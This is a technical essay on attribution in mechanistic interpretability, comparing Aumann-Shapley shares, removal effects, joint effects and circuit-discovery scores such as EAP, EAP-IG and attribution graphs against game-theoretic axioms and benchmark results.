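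The sketch has a second gap because Apollo Research's list omits non-decreasing positivity, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need to obtain one-way routes. The stronger coordinate axiom mostly closes this gap for methods that average over routes, even routes that double back. If the perpendicular directions must get nothing for every smooth metric, then every movement away from the line must cancel against an opposite movement at the same state, so such detours don't affect the shares.

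Whether the stronger axiom is reasonable depends on the layer. Apollo Research argues that hidden layers have no obviously preferred coordinates. This is convincing for the numbers inside a head and for the running total that heads add their outputs to. It is less convincing for ReLU neurons, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Those neurons can be rescaled without changing the network's function, but after a general rotation, separate ReLU units could no longer compute the same function.

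### The choice of directions

A drawback of independence from coordinates is that, on a single prompt, the method always identifies the activation's own direction as the one that mattered in a layer. Apollo Research acknowledges this in the discussion below the post, and adds that taking the result at face value would make every activation its own feature, which is "clearly nonsense".

In the running example, the shares depend heavily on the choice of axes. They are 4/3 and 2/3 with the original axes, and 2 and 0 with one axis along the activation. By rotating two perpendicular axes, we can give one of them any share between about −0.54 and 2.54, with the other making up the total of 2. All of these are Aumann-Shapley shares of the same change in the same metric, and every pair satisfies completeness. If the axes don't have to be perpendicular, the shares have no limit, since ḡ · v can take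 any value as the piece v varies.

Apollo Research's remedy is to look for a small set of directions that the network reuses across many inputs. It first tried to measure the strength of a connection by applying integrated gradients to the dataset as a whole, but positive and negative contributions canceled. It now takes the root mean square of the shares on individual inputs. This loses completeness, but Apollo reports no case in which an obviously important connection got a score of zero, at least with well-chosen directions. Evidence that the directions are well chosen has to come from something other than the shares, such as reuse across inputs or the effects of changing a direction inside the running network.

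## Does a share predict what removing the component would do?

A head's removal effect is how much the metric falls when the head is set to its baseline. If the head doesn't interact with other components, its removal effect equals its share, so removing a head with a share of 0.5 lowers the metric by 0.5. If it does interact with them, the removal effect can be larger or smaller than the share, or have the opposite sign.

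### Two circuits with the same shares

Suppose components a and b both go from a baseline of 0 to 1 in each of two circuits. In the first, the metric is a + b − ab, which is 1 if either component is on, so each backs up the other. In the second, the metric is ab, which is 0 if either component is off.

Along the straight line, both activations equal t. The slope in a is 1 − t in the first circuit and t in the second, and both average ½, so every Aumann-Shapley share is ½. But removing a leaves the first metric at 1, because b is still on, and lowers the second from 1 to 0. The table also includes a circuit without interaction.

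| Metric | Share of each component | Effect of switching one on alone | Removal effect of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b − ab | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Because a and b are interchangeable in each metric, any method that satisfies completeness and gives interchangeable components equal shares must also give them ½ each. Someone who sees only the shares can't tell whether removing a would destroy the behavior or leave it intact.

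The reason is that removal lowers a from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1, whereas the straight line moves a and b together. The two paths therefore meet only at the actual state.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls connections that combine in these three ways OR, AND and ADDER gates, and treats every circuit as a combination of them. It proves that switching connections off from the actual state can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Switching connections on from the baseline can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. Each test cannot fully recover one kind of gate because it measures zero effect there, as the table shows.

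The type of gate a circuit contains also depends on the direction of the comparison. From (1, 1) back to (0, 0), the metric a + b − ab doesn't reach 0 until both components are off. Exchanging the actual and contrasting prompts therefore turns a backup pair into a pair in which both changes are necessary, but it only changes the sign of the Aumann-Shapley shares.

### Joint effects

To separate these circuits, we can break the metric into joint effects, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in 1963. Let v(S) be the metric when the components in group S have their actual values and all others are at baseline. The joint effect d(S) is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the baseline metric and the joint effects of all smaller groups inside S. For one and two components,

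d(a) = v(a) − v(∅)

d(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

where ∅ is the empty group. In the backup circuit, a and b each have an effect of 1 alone, and their joint effect is −1 because the second adds nothing to the first. In the circuit ab, neither has an effect alone and the joint effect is 1.

Three quantities then differ only in how they count joint effects:

- The total change in the metric is the sum of d(S) over all nonempty groups.
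- The removal effect of component i is the sum of d(S) over the groups that contain i, because removing i eliminates those joint effects and no others.
- The Shapley-Shubik share of component i is the sum of d(S)/|S| over the same groups, where |S| is the number of components in S.

The Aumann-Shapley method also counts each joint effect once in total, but it may divide the effect unequally. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) extended joint effects to continuous activations by letting the actual values vary. Each group then has a function of its members' activations that is zero whenever any member is at its baseline. They proved that a metric splits into such functions in only one way.

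In the running example, a²b, the whole metric is a joint effect of a and b, so removing either component reduces it to zero. The Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik methods divide the metric differently, but no division can assign the full amount to each component.

### Why completeness and removal effects conflict

No complete method can give shares equal to the removal effects for every metric. The removal effects add up to the sum of |S|d(S), because each joint effect d(S) is counted once for every member of its group S. A complete method's shares add up to the total change, which counts each joint effect once. The two totals are equal only if the sum of (|S| − 1)d(S) is zero. For the metric ab that sum is 1, so no complete method can match the removal effects there. Unlike the incompatibilities that Friedman and Moulin found, this conflict doesn't depend on the additivity or dummy axioms.

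The joint effects can also cancel. In the metric (a + b − ab) + cd, with all four activations at 1, a and b back each other up, while c and d are both necessary for the last term. Removing a, b, c or d alone lowers the metric by 0, 0, 1 or 1, respectively. These effects sum to the total of 2, but every share is ½. Removal effects that add up to the total are therefore not evidence that the components act independently.

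The gap between a component's share and the effect of removing it grows with the size of the group. If a behavior requires all 12 heads in a layer, each head has a share of 1/12, but removing any one of them destroys the behavior. Each head also has a share of 1/12 when any one of the 12 is enough to produce the behavior, but in that case removing 11 of them changes nothing.

Even the sign of a share can fail to predict whether removing the component would raise or lower the metric. If the metric is a + b − 1.5ab, each component has a share of ¼ at (1, 1), but removing either one raises the metric from ½ to 1. If the metric is a + b − 2ab, both shares are zero at the same point, but removing either component raises the metric from 0 to 1.

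We can bound the error for a smooth metric. The gap between component i's Aumann-Shapley share and its removal effect is at most

½ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

where j runs over the other components and Mᵢⱼ is the largest size of the mixed derivative ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ between baseline and actual values. At stage t of the straight line, component j still has a fraction 1 − t of its distance to cover, whereas in the removal test it is already at its actual value. The average of 1 − t is ½. Both small circuits reach this bound, with a mixed derivative of 1 or −1 and a gap of ½. Weak interactions can also accumulate. With 12 heads at 1 and mixed derivatives of at most 0.1, the gap could be as large as 0.55.

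Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives each component its slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small if the metric is nearly linear. Their bound on the remainder assumes that the method gives similar shares for metrics with similar values. The Aumann-Shapley method violates this assumption, because a tiny but steep ripple in the metric can change the shares a lot. Bounding its remainder therefore requires bounding the derivatives themselves.

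Shares do predict the effects of some removals exactly. If a group of components doesn't interact with anything outside it, its members' shares sum to the effect of removing the group. This follows from completeness, additivity and dummy. For example, the backup pair's shares sum to 1, which is the effect of removing both components. For the group that contains every component, completeness alone is enough.

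### What shares reveal about small changes

Researchers also use shares to predict what would happen if a component changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) that shares may give no information about the effect of such a change. Their theorem is about a model's inputs, but it also covers a hidden layer if we treat the layer's activations as the inputs.

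They set the problem up as a statistical test. A user sees only the shares and must decide which of two behaviors the model has near the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls as a particular input increases. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behavior, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Someone who ignores the model and flips a fair coin scores ½ on both. A biased coin raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two always sum to 1.

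By the theorem, no test based on the shares of a complete and linear method can bring this sum above 1. "Linear" here only requires that when the model is a sum of functions that each involve one input, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone. Every method that satisfies completeness, additivity and dummy meets this condition.

The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighborhood in which the user wants to know the model's behavior. A black image or a vector of zeros usually does.
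2. The class of possible models must be rich enough. For each behavior in question, it must include models that behave that way in the neighborhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this for any behavior made of straight pieces.

An example with one component shows how the proof works. Suppose the component's value, a, is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual state, and the user cares about values between 0.9 and 1.1. One metric equals a in that range and runs in a straight line from 1 at a = 0 to 0.9 at a = 0.9. The other equals 2 − a in that range and runs in a straight line from 1 at a = 0 to 1.1 at a = 0.9. Both metrics equal 1 at the baseline and at the actual state, so by completeness the component's share is 0 in both cases. But near the actual state, the first metric rises with a and the second falls. We can give the component any other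 share of either metric by changing the metric's value at the baseline, without changing its behavior near a = 1.

In this example, however, a's share equals its removal effect. Both are 0, because setting a to 0 leaves the metric at 1. Shares also equal removal effects in the proof's constructions when the baseline is a single point, because those constructions are sums of functions of single inputs. The theorem is therefore about nudging an input, and it doesn't show that shares fail to predict removal.

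That result follows from the two small circuits, ab and a + b − ab. They have the same shares, so a test that uses only the shares must give the same answer for both. If it predicts with probability p that removing a would destroy the behavior, it is right with probability p for ab and 1 − p for a + b − ab. Specificity and sensitivity therefore again sum to at most 1. Here the shares fail because components interact, whereas for nudges they fail because the metric can curve between the baseline and the actual value.

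For small enough changes, the slope at the actual state predicts the effect better than a share does. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the slope can distinguish a model that is sensitive to an input from one that is nearly flat, provided the neighborhood is small enough for that model. A share can't, because it also depends on the model's behavior near the baseline.

A worst-case theorem may reveal little about typical models, so the paper also includes a result about averages. It covers models of the form cxⁿ − x at x = 1, with c drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the share and the slope differ in sign for between a quarter and a half of these models, although the class is too simple for the main theorem to apply.

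They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images, training ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They tested how well attribution scores predicted the direction of the model's response and whether it would be unusually large. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value, were close to random guessing in almost every case. Slopes and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

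The tables are good evidence that shares are a poor guide to small changes in real networks. The images are weaker evidence against completeness in particular, because methods without it also failed and each test varied only one pixel. None of the experiments tested hidden components or removal.

In the circuit a + b − 2ab, both components have a share of zero, but removing either one changes the metric by 1. A share near zero therefore doesn't show that a component has no effect. Liu and colleagues made this inference from Shapley values near zero in their study of which eligibility rules for cancer trials affect the measured benefit of treatment.

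Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly, which can take many evaluations. In their example, detecting whether any of ten inputs matters takes about 20,000 evaluations to reach 90 percent sensitivity with no false alarms. Testing removal takes far fewer because each component has only one alternative state to check, so one extra run per component gives the exact answer.

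Some later papers misreport the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem is about what one can infer from such methods, so it would apply to nothing if none existed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau correctly describe it as showing that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score doesn't establish that an input is important for the prediction.

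### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility theorem, which concerns rankings of inputs across retrained models. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one input above another whenever the first has the higher importance score in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
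- It is complete if it ranks every pair of inputs. This has nothing to do with shares summing to a total.

The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, and a stable ranking must be the same for both models, so a ranking that is both faithful and stable can't order the pair. The researchers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

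The proof follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the important question is how often the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues derive it for inputs that play interchangeable roles in the data, if training is random and has no built-in bias toward any of them. Correlation alone isn't enough. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 switched order in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, switched order in only 2 percent.

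They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 tree-based models on each with different random seeds. In 71 datasets (92 percent), at least two inputs had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 (68 percent), at least one such pair was unstable, meaning that the less common order appeared in more than 10 percent of the models. Unstable pairs occurred in 35 percent of datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93 percent of the rest.

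They call the 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are often too few to reveal a pair that is truly near the threshold. But a dataset counts as unstable if any one of its pairs crosses the threshold, which pushes the figure up. They calculate that a pair whose true rate is only 5 percent still crosses it 7.5 percent of the time. With 50 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross in 98 percent of cases. This may explain part of the difference between small and large datasets. They also note that benchmark datasets may not be representative.

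The theorem doesn't constrain an audit of one fixed model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed training pipeline with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking. An auditor of a deployed model can give up stability across retraining and keep the other two properties. The remaining instability comes from numerical error, which more computation can reduce. When Caraker and colleagues repeatedly approximated Shapley values for a single fixed network, 11 percent of pairs were unstable with 50 background samples and 4 percent with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87 percent of pairs were unstable.

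The theorem matters if someone applies an audit of one version of a model to the next, or makes a general claim about models trained in a certain way. An input such as income means the same thing after retraining, but neuron 17 in one network generally doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in another. A stable ranking of components therefore isn't defined until researchers match the components of the two networks. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, may preserve enough of the correspondence for the theorem to apply.

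Caraker and colleagues propose averaging importance scores over many retrained models and reporting ties. The averages describe the training procedure, so they can't replace the shares of the model that people will use. Their advice to report a total for each correlated group is more useful for a fixed model. A backup pair is a natural group, since its total share correctly predicts the effect of removing both members.

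### Is completeness worth having?

Some interpretability researchers conclude that completeness is the wrong thing to ask for, because the effects of separate causes often don't add up to the total. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing just one does nothing, so assigning each head half the answer doesn't match the result of any experiment on one head. Making the shares add up also means counting slopes near the baseline as much as slopes near the actual state, even if nobody wants to know how the network behaves near the baseline.

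Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make the usual reply, that completeness gives the size of a score its meaning. A method that satisfies additivity, dummy, symmetry and scale invariance still satisfies them after we double all its scores, so those axioms don't fix the size, but completeness rules out the doubled version.

This is a good defense of scores that have no other interpretation, but removal effects have a definite size even though they violate completeness. A removal effect of 0.7 logits means that the metric would fall by 0.7 logits if the component were removed. To fix the scale, it would be enough to use a weaker axiom, which gives a component the whole change if it is the only one that affects the metric. Removal effects satisfy this axiom. Completeness adds the requirement to count each joint effect exactly once.

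Counting joint effects once is useful for accounting. In the backup circuit, the shares show that the two components together account for all of the behavior, whereas the removal effects are all zero and could suggest that neither component is involved. Shares can also be added across several heads, or used to measure how much of the change a proposed circuit leaves out. Completeness is therefore useful for dividing a total, but it is no reason to treat a share as a prediction of what removing the component would do.

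### Scores for groups

Groups of components can be given scores as well, so that joint effects don't have to be assigned to single components. If every group gets a score, the natural choice is its joint effect. These scores sum to the total change, and the scores of all groups that include a component sum to the exact effect of removing it. Completeness and accurate removal effects are then compatible, because a removal effect is a sum of scores rather than a single score.

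But 12 heads have 4,095 nonempty groups, so most methods score only groups up to some size k. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each group of size k or less its own joint effect, and divides each larger joint effect equally among the groups of size k inside it. With k = 2, a, b and the pair score 1, 1 and −1 in the backup circuit, and 0, 0 and 1 in the circuit ab. These scores are enough to tell the circuits apart and calculate every removal effect.

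The scores are less accurate when larger groups interact. For abc at (1, 1, 1), the index with k = 2 gives each of the three pairs ⅓. The two pairs that include a add up to ⅔, but removing a lowers the output by 1. In general, when s components have a joint effect, the scores that include a given component add up to k/s of the effect of removing it. If 12 heads are all necessary, the pair scores for each head add up to only a sixth of its removal effect.

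Integrated Hessians, another score for pairs, applies integrated gradients twice. For ab it gives ¼ to each component and ½ to the pair, so each component gets separate credit for something neither can do alone. Adding up the scores that involve a predicts a removal effect of ¾ for ab (the correct value is 1) and ¼ for a + b − ab (the correct value is 0). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a corrected version, exact for both circuits, that first gives single components and pairs their full joint effects and then applies the original formula only to what remains.

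Group scores are only as informative as the quantity they divide. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, calculated joint effects for heads in three language models and concluded that heads in early layers are redundant. But he defined a group's value as the entropy of its heads' outputs, which measures how varied they are, rather than as a change in the model's behavior. In the first layer of one model, BERT, nearly all the values for pairs are 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500, which is the number of examples he used. His formula gives that number whenever each head's output is different on every example, whether or not the heads do similar work.

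A more direct way to find backups is to remove components in pairs. For a layer of 12 heads, this takes 79 runs of the network: one unmodified, 12 with one head removed and 66 with two removed. For 144 heads, it takes 10,441. If removing two heads together lowers the metric by much more than the sum of their separate removal effects, they probably back each other up. This test would still miss three heads that all do the same job, because the metric doesn't fall until all three are removed.

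## How do the scores used to find circuits measure against the axioms?

Removing components one at a time already takes a lot of compute when the components are a language model's connections. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, has 32,491 connections among its attention heads and its MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. Researchers looking for circuits therefore usually estimate the effect of removing each connection from a few runs, rank the connections by these estimates, and keep the top ones.

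### From patching to slopes

Activation patching measures a removal effect directly, with a contrasting prompt as the baseline:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the actual prompt, but replace component u's activation xᵤ with the stored x′ᵤ and let the later layers respond.
3. Score u by how far the metric falls.

To patch the connection from u to v, one makes the replacement only in what v receives. Every connection needs its own run.

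Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects at once from slopes at the actual prompt:

score(u) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂F/∂xᵤ

The dot again stands for a sum of entry-by-entry products. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the idea to connections and called it edge attribution patching (EAP):

score(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · ∂F/∂vᵢₙ

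Here vᵢₙ is v's total input. Since v receives the sum of what earlier components wrote, the same slope applies to every connection into v. Scoring the whole network takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

For a²b at (1, 2) with a baseline of zero, these slopes give scores of 4 and 2, while patching gives 2 and 2. The estimate fails completely if the metric is the KL divergence from the model's normal output. That divergence is at its minimum on the unmodified run, so every slope and every score is zero.

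Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the slopes over m blends of the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, is

score(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂vᵢₙ at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

where e and e′ are the embeddings of the actual and contrasting prompts and k runs from 1 to m. They use m = 5. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argued that a straight path spends too many of its steps where the slopes are nearly zero. Their method starts at the actual activation and moves toward the contrasting one by gradient descent:

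next point = current point − g/‖g‖

Here g is the slope of the squared distance between the model's output at the current point and its output with the contrasting activation. The score is again xᵤ − x′ᵤ times the average slope at the points visited. Circuits found with this score are reported to be up to 17.7 percent more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods on six datasets. A circuit is faithful if it preserves the behavior when everything outside it is set to its contrasting value.

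### Where EAP-IG's path runs

Later papers differ on which quantities EAP-IG interpolates. Zhang and colleagues describe a line from one activation of u to the other. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the line in terms of v's input and say that the method satisfies completeness. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, describe an activation path in their introduction but interpolate between embeddings in their method.

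The original formula interpolates the embeddings. Hanna and colleagues contrast it with a method that Marks and colleagues proposed at about the same time, which interpolates the components' outputs one layer at a time. The two versions have different properties and appear in the benchmark described below as EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations.

Suppose a hidden layer computes y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₂, the metric is y₁y₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The metric then changes by 1 in total.

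| Method | y₁ | y₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

As the inputs move, y₁ = t² and y₂ = t, so the output's average slope is 1/2 with respect to y₁ and 1/3 with respect to y₂. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies each average slope by the neuron's full change, which is 1, so the scores sum to 5/6. They fall short by 1/6 because y₁ changes mostly late in the path, when the slope with respect to y₁ is high, and averaging the slope over the whole path ignores this. Conductance, the hidden-layer path method described earlier, multiplies the slope at each step by the neuron's change during that step, which recovers the missing 1/6.

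The shortfall can be much larger. If x₁ starts at −1 instead of 0, y₁ starts and ends at 1, so EAP-IG-inputs gives y₁ a score of 0. It gives y₂ a score of 1/3, which leaves two thirds of the total unassigned.

EAP-IG-activations applies the Aumann-Shapley method to one layer while everything the layer doesn't affect keeps its value from the actual prompt. The scores in a layer therefore sum to the effect of patching the whole layer. That equals the total change only if nothing bypasses the layer, but in a transformer, the running total that heads add their outputs to bypasses most layers. Suppose two heads in different layers each go from 0 to 1, neither affects the other, and the metric is their product. Moving either head alone while the other stays at 1 gives it a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, although the metric changes by only 1.

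A third property of Seth and colleagues' formula is that the scores of the connections into v sum to the effect of replacing v's whole input. This holds because the changes in everything v receives add up to the change in its input. Their claim of completeness is correct in this narrow sense, but it isn't true of the method Hanna and colleagues defined.

All these sums assume many steps. As published, both versions sample the path at 1/5, 2/5 and so on up to 1, which gives too much weight to the end near the actual prompt. For the product ab with both activations going from 0 to 1, five steps give each component 0.6 instead of 0.5. Sampling at the midpoints of the steps would remove this error without adding computation.

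### Complete over a cut

No sensible score for connections can sum to the total over the whole network, because a signal crosses several connections on its way to the output. Suppose an embedding e goes from 0 to 1, a head outputs 2e, and the metric is the sum of the two, so it goes from 0 to 3. Everything here is linear, and all the methods that average slopes along a straight line agree:

| Connection | Score |
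| --- | --- |
| Embedding → output | 1 |
| Embedding → head | 2 |
| Head → output | 2 |

The scores sum to 5 because the 2 that passes through the head counts once on the way in and once on the way out. The scores over a cut, a set of connections that every route from input to output crosses exactly once, sum to 3. This network has two cuts, the connections that leave the embedding and the connections that enter the output.

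A percentage of the attribution over all connections is hard to interpret because a signal counts once for each connection it crosses. A signal that passes through five components counts six times, so long routes look more important than short ones that carry the same amount.

In a nonlinear network, the methods differ in which cuts they are complete over. EAP-IG-inputs is complete over the connections that leave the embeddings, because the embeddings move in a straight line. EAP-IG-activations is complete if the component is the whole running total at one depth, because everything passes through it. Conductance, applied to connections, is complete over every cut, because the metric's change at each step is the sum, over the connections in the cut, of the slope times the connection's change. It needs no more passes than EAP-IG-inputs, which already runs the network at every step and could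 store the activations.

### The methods against the axioms

| Method | Completeness | Additivity | Dummy | Scale invariance | Layer consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for single matching parts |
| Attribution patching | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EAP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Only where connections leave the embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
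| EAP-IG-activations | Over a layer, for the effect of patching it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EAP-GP | No | For metrics of the same output | Yes | No | No |
| Conductance on connections | Over every cut | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Completeness.** Activation patching fails this axiom because it counts a joint effect once for every component involved, and attribution patching and EAP fail it because they use the slope at only one state. EAP-GP fails it because its path can stop before every entry reaches its contrasting value. The running example shows this if a and b are two entries of one activation and a²b is also the model's output. With very small steps, the descent keeps b² − a²/2 fixed at 3.5. When a reaches 0, the output already matches the contrasting output, so the path stops with b at about 1.87 instead of 0. The scores for a and b are about 1.95 and 0.67, which sum to 2.62 instead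 of 2.

**Additivity.** Patching takes differences of the metric and the other methods take slopes, so the scores for two metrics add up to the score for their sum. EAP-GP also needs the path to be the same for each metric. Its path depends on the model's output rather than the metric, so the scores for two logits of one model add up. They wouldn't if a researcher chose a separate path using each metric.

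A component that can never change the metric has a removal effect of zero and a slope of zero at every state, so every method gives it a score of zero, as the dummy axiom requires.

**Scale invariance.** As shown earlier, changing an activation's units multiplies its change and divides its slope by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Patching puts the model in the same state whatever the units. But the direction of steepest descent depends on the units, so EAP-GP follows a different path after rescaling. If we measure b in units twice as large in the example above, EAP-GP's scores become 1.76 and 0.69.

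**Layer consistency.** Replacing an input has the same effect as replacing a neuron that only that input feeds. But if a neuron computes x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the inputs' removal effects add up to 2, while the neuron's is 1. Attribution patching and EAP fail even with one input. If y = x² and the metric is y, with x at 1 and the same baseline, the score is 2 at the input and 1 at the neuron. The earlier table is a counterexample for both versions of EAP-IG, because the Aumann-Shapley shares of the inputs there are 2/3 and 1/3. EAP-GP builds a separate path from each activation, and its formula doesn't guarantee that the results agree across layers.

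### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took another approach, which was to change the network until the choice of path no longer mattered. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers first train transcoders, which imitate the input and output of each MLP with a small number of active features. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on the prompt. After that, the input to any feature t is a weighted sum:

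inputₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + constant

where s runs over earlier features and embeddings, aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ is a fixed weight. The connection from s to t gets a score of aₛwₛₜ.

All the mixed derivatives of this sum are zero, so every one-way path gives the same shares. These shares equal the removal effects and add up exactly to the feature's input minus the constant. So completeness and removal effects, which usually conflict, are compatible for direct effects between features.

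But freezing an attention weight changes how credit is divided. When an attention weight multiplies a piece of information, the Aumann-Shapley method splits the product equally between them. Freezing the weight at its actual value instead gives all the credit to the information and none to whatever made the head attend to that position. An attribution graph can therefore show what information a head moved without showing why it attended there.

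Indirect effects are still nonlinear, because each feature has a threshold. Suppose a feature receives 1 from each of two earlier features, and its activation is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.5. Its activation is then 0.5. Removing either earlier feature lowers it by only 0.5, to 0, although each connection has a score of 1.

The larger question is how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes each transcoder's error as an extra source in the graph, which keeps the sums exact. The graph therefore satisfies completeness however poorly the transcoders imitate the MLPs. Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce a complete graph, with all the MLPs' credit assigned to the errors.

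*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses features only for the differences between two models and lets signals between features pass through the original MLPs. These connections are therefore not linear, so a rule for dividing credit is needed again. The paper uses relevance propagation, which passes credit backward one layer at a time.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay active when a text is paraphrased. They compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing, for nine replacement networks (sparse autoencoders and transcoders) on five open models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one.

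| Change to the sentence | Average overlap across layers | Approximate features kept, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 0.37 to 0.79 | 11 to 18 |
| Every content word replaced | 0.18 to 0.62 | 6 to 15 |
| Full rewrite by a language model | 0.13 to 0.54 | 5 to 14 |

The headline figures, falls of 73 and 95 percent, come from the worst layer of the weakest network, an autoencoder for GPT-2. On average across layers, a full rewrite changed most of the top features in three of the nine networks. This is still a serious problem for anyone who infers a model's reasoning from its top few features. But some of the change may come from the model itself, which changed its predicted next word on 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases. Retraining the GPT-2 autoencoder to withstand such changes cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90 percent, but only two or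 three of the 20 features provably stayed in place.

The tests cover lists of active features. Attribution graphs may be more stable than these lists because they select features by their effect on an answer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that graphs for a given concept share a stable core of features across prompts.

### Do more axioms find better circuits?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, offers the broadest comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tested circuit-finding methods on four language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and choosing the right name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and computed

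faithfulness = (metric of circuit − metric at baseline) / (metric of full model − metric at baseline)

with everything outside the circuit set to its value on the contrasting prompt. They summarize the curve in two ways. CMD is its average distance from 1, so 0 is best. CPR is the average faithfulness itself, and it can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit. On that model, a score of 1 means that a method ranks every true connection above every false one, and 0.5 is chance.

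Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give results for 11 pairs of model and task, which average as follows:

| Method | CMD | CPR | Known circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |

Random circuits have an average CMD of 0.72, so all three methods do better than chance. Averaging slopes along a path clearly improves CPR. But EAP-IG-activations, which is complete over each layer in the sense above, has the worst average CMD of the three. This is due to two results for one model on science questions, and without them its average would be the best. It also recovers the known circuit best. These figures don't show a consistent advantage for completeness.

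Activation patching on connections, which measures the exact effect of removing each one, did well on the names task in GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, its CMD on the same task was 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections one at a time may poorly predict the effect of removing them together.

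The second explanation has a simple basis in cost sharing. Faithfulness measures what a group of components achieves with all the others at baseline, and neither shares nor removal effects rank components by that. Suppose the metric is ab + 0.6c, with all three activations at 1. The shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so the top two components by share are c and either a or b, and that circuit achieves 0.6. The removal effects are 1, 1 and 0.6, so the top two by removal effect are a and b, the best pair, which achieves 1. Now replace ab with a + b − ab, so that a and b back each other up. The shares are the same, but the removal effects of a and b are now 0. The best one-component circuit is a or b, which achieves 1, but c ranks first by both share and removal effect and achieves only 0.6. So a method could satisfy every axiom in the table and still choose a poor circuit.

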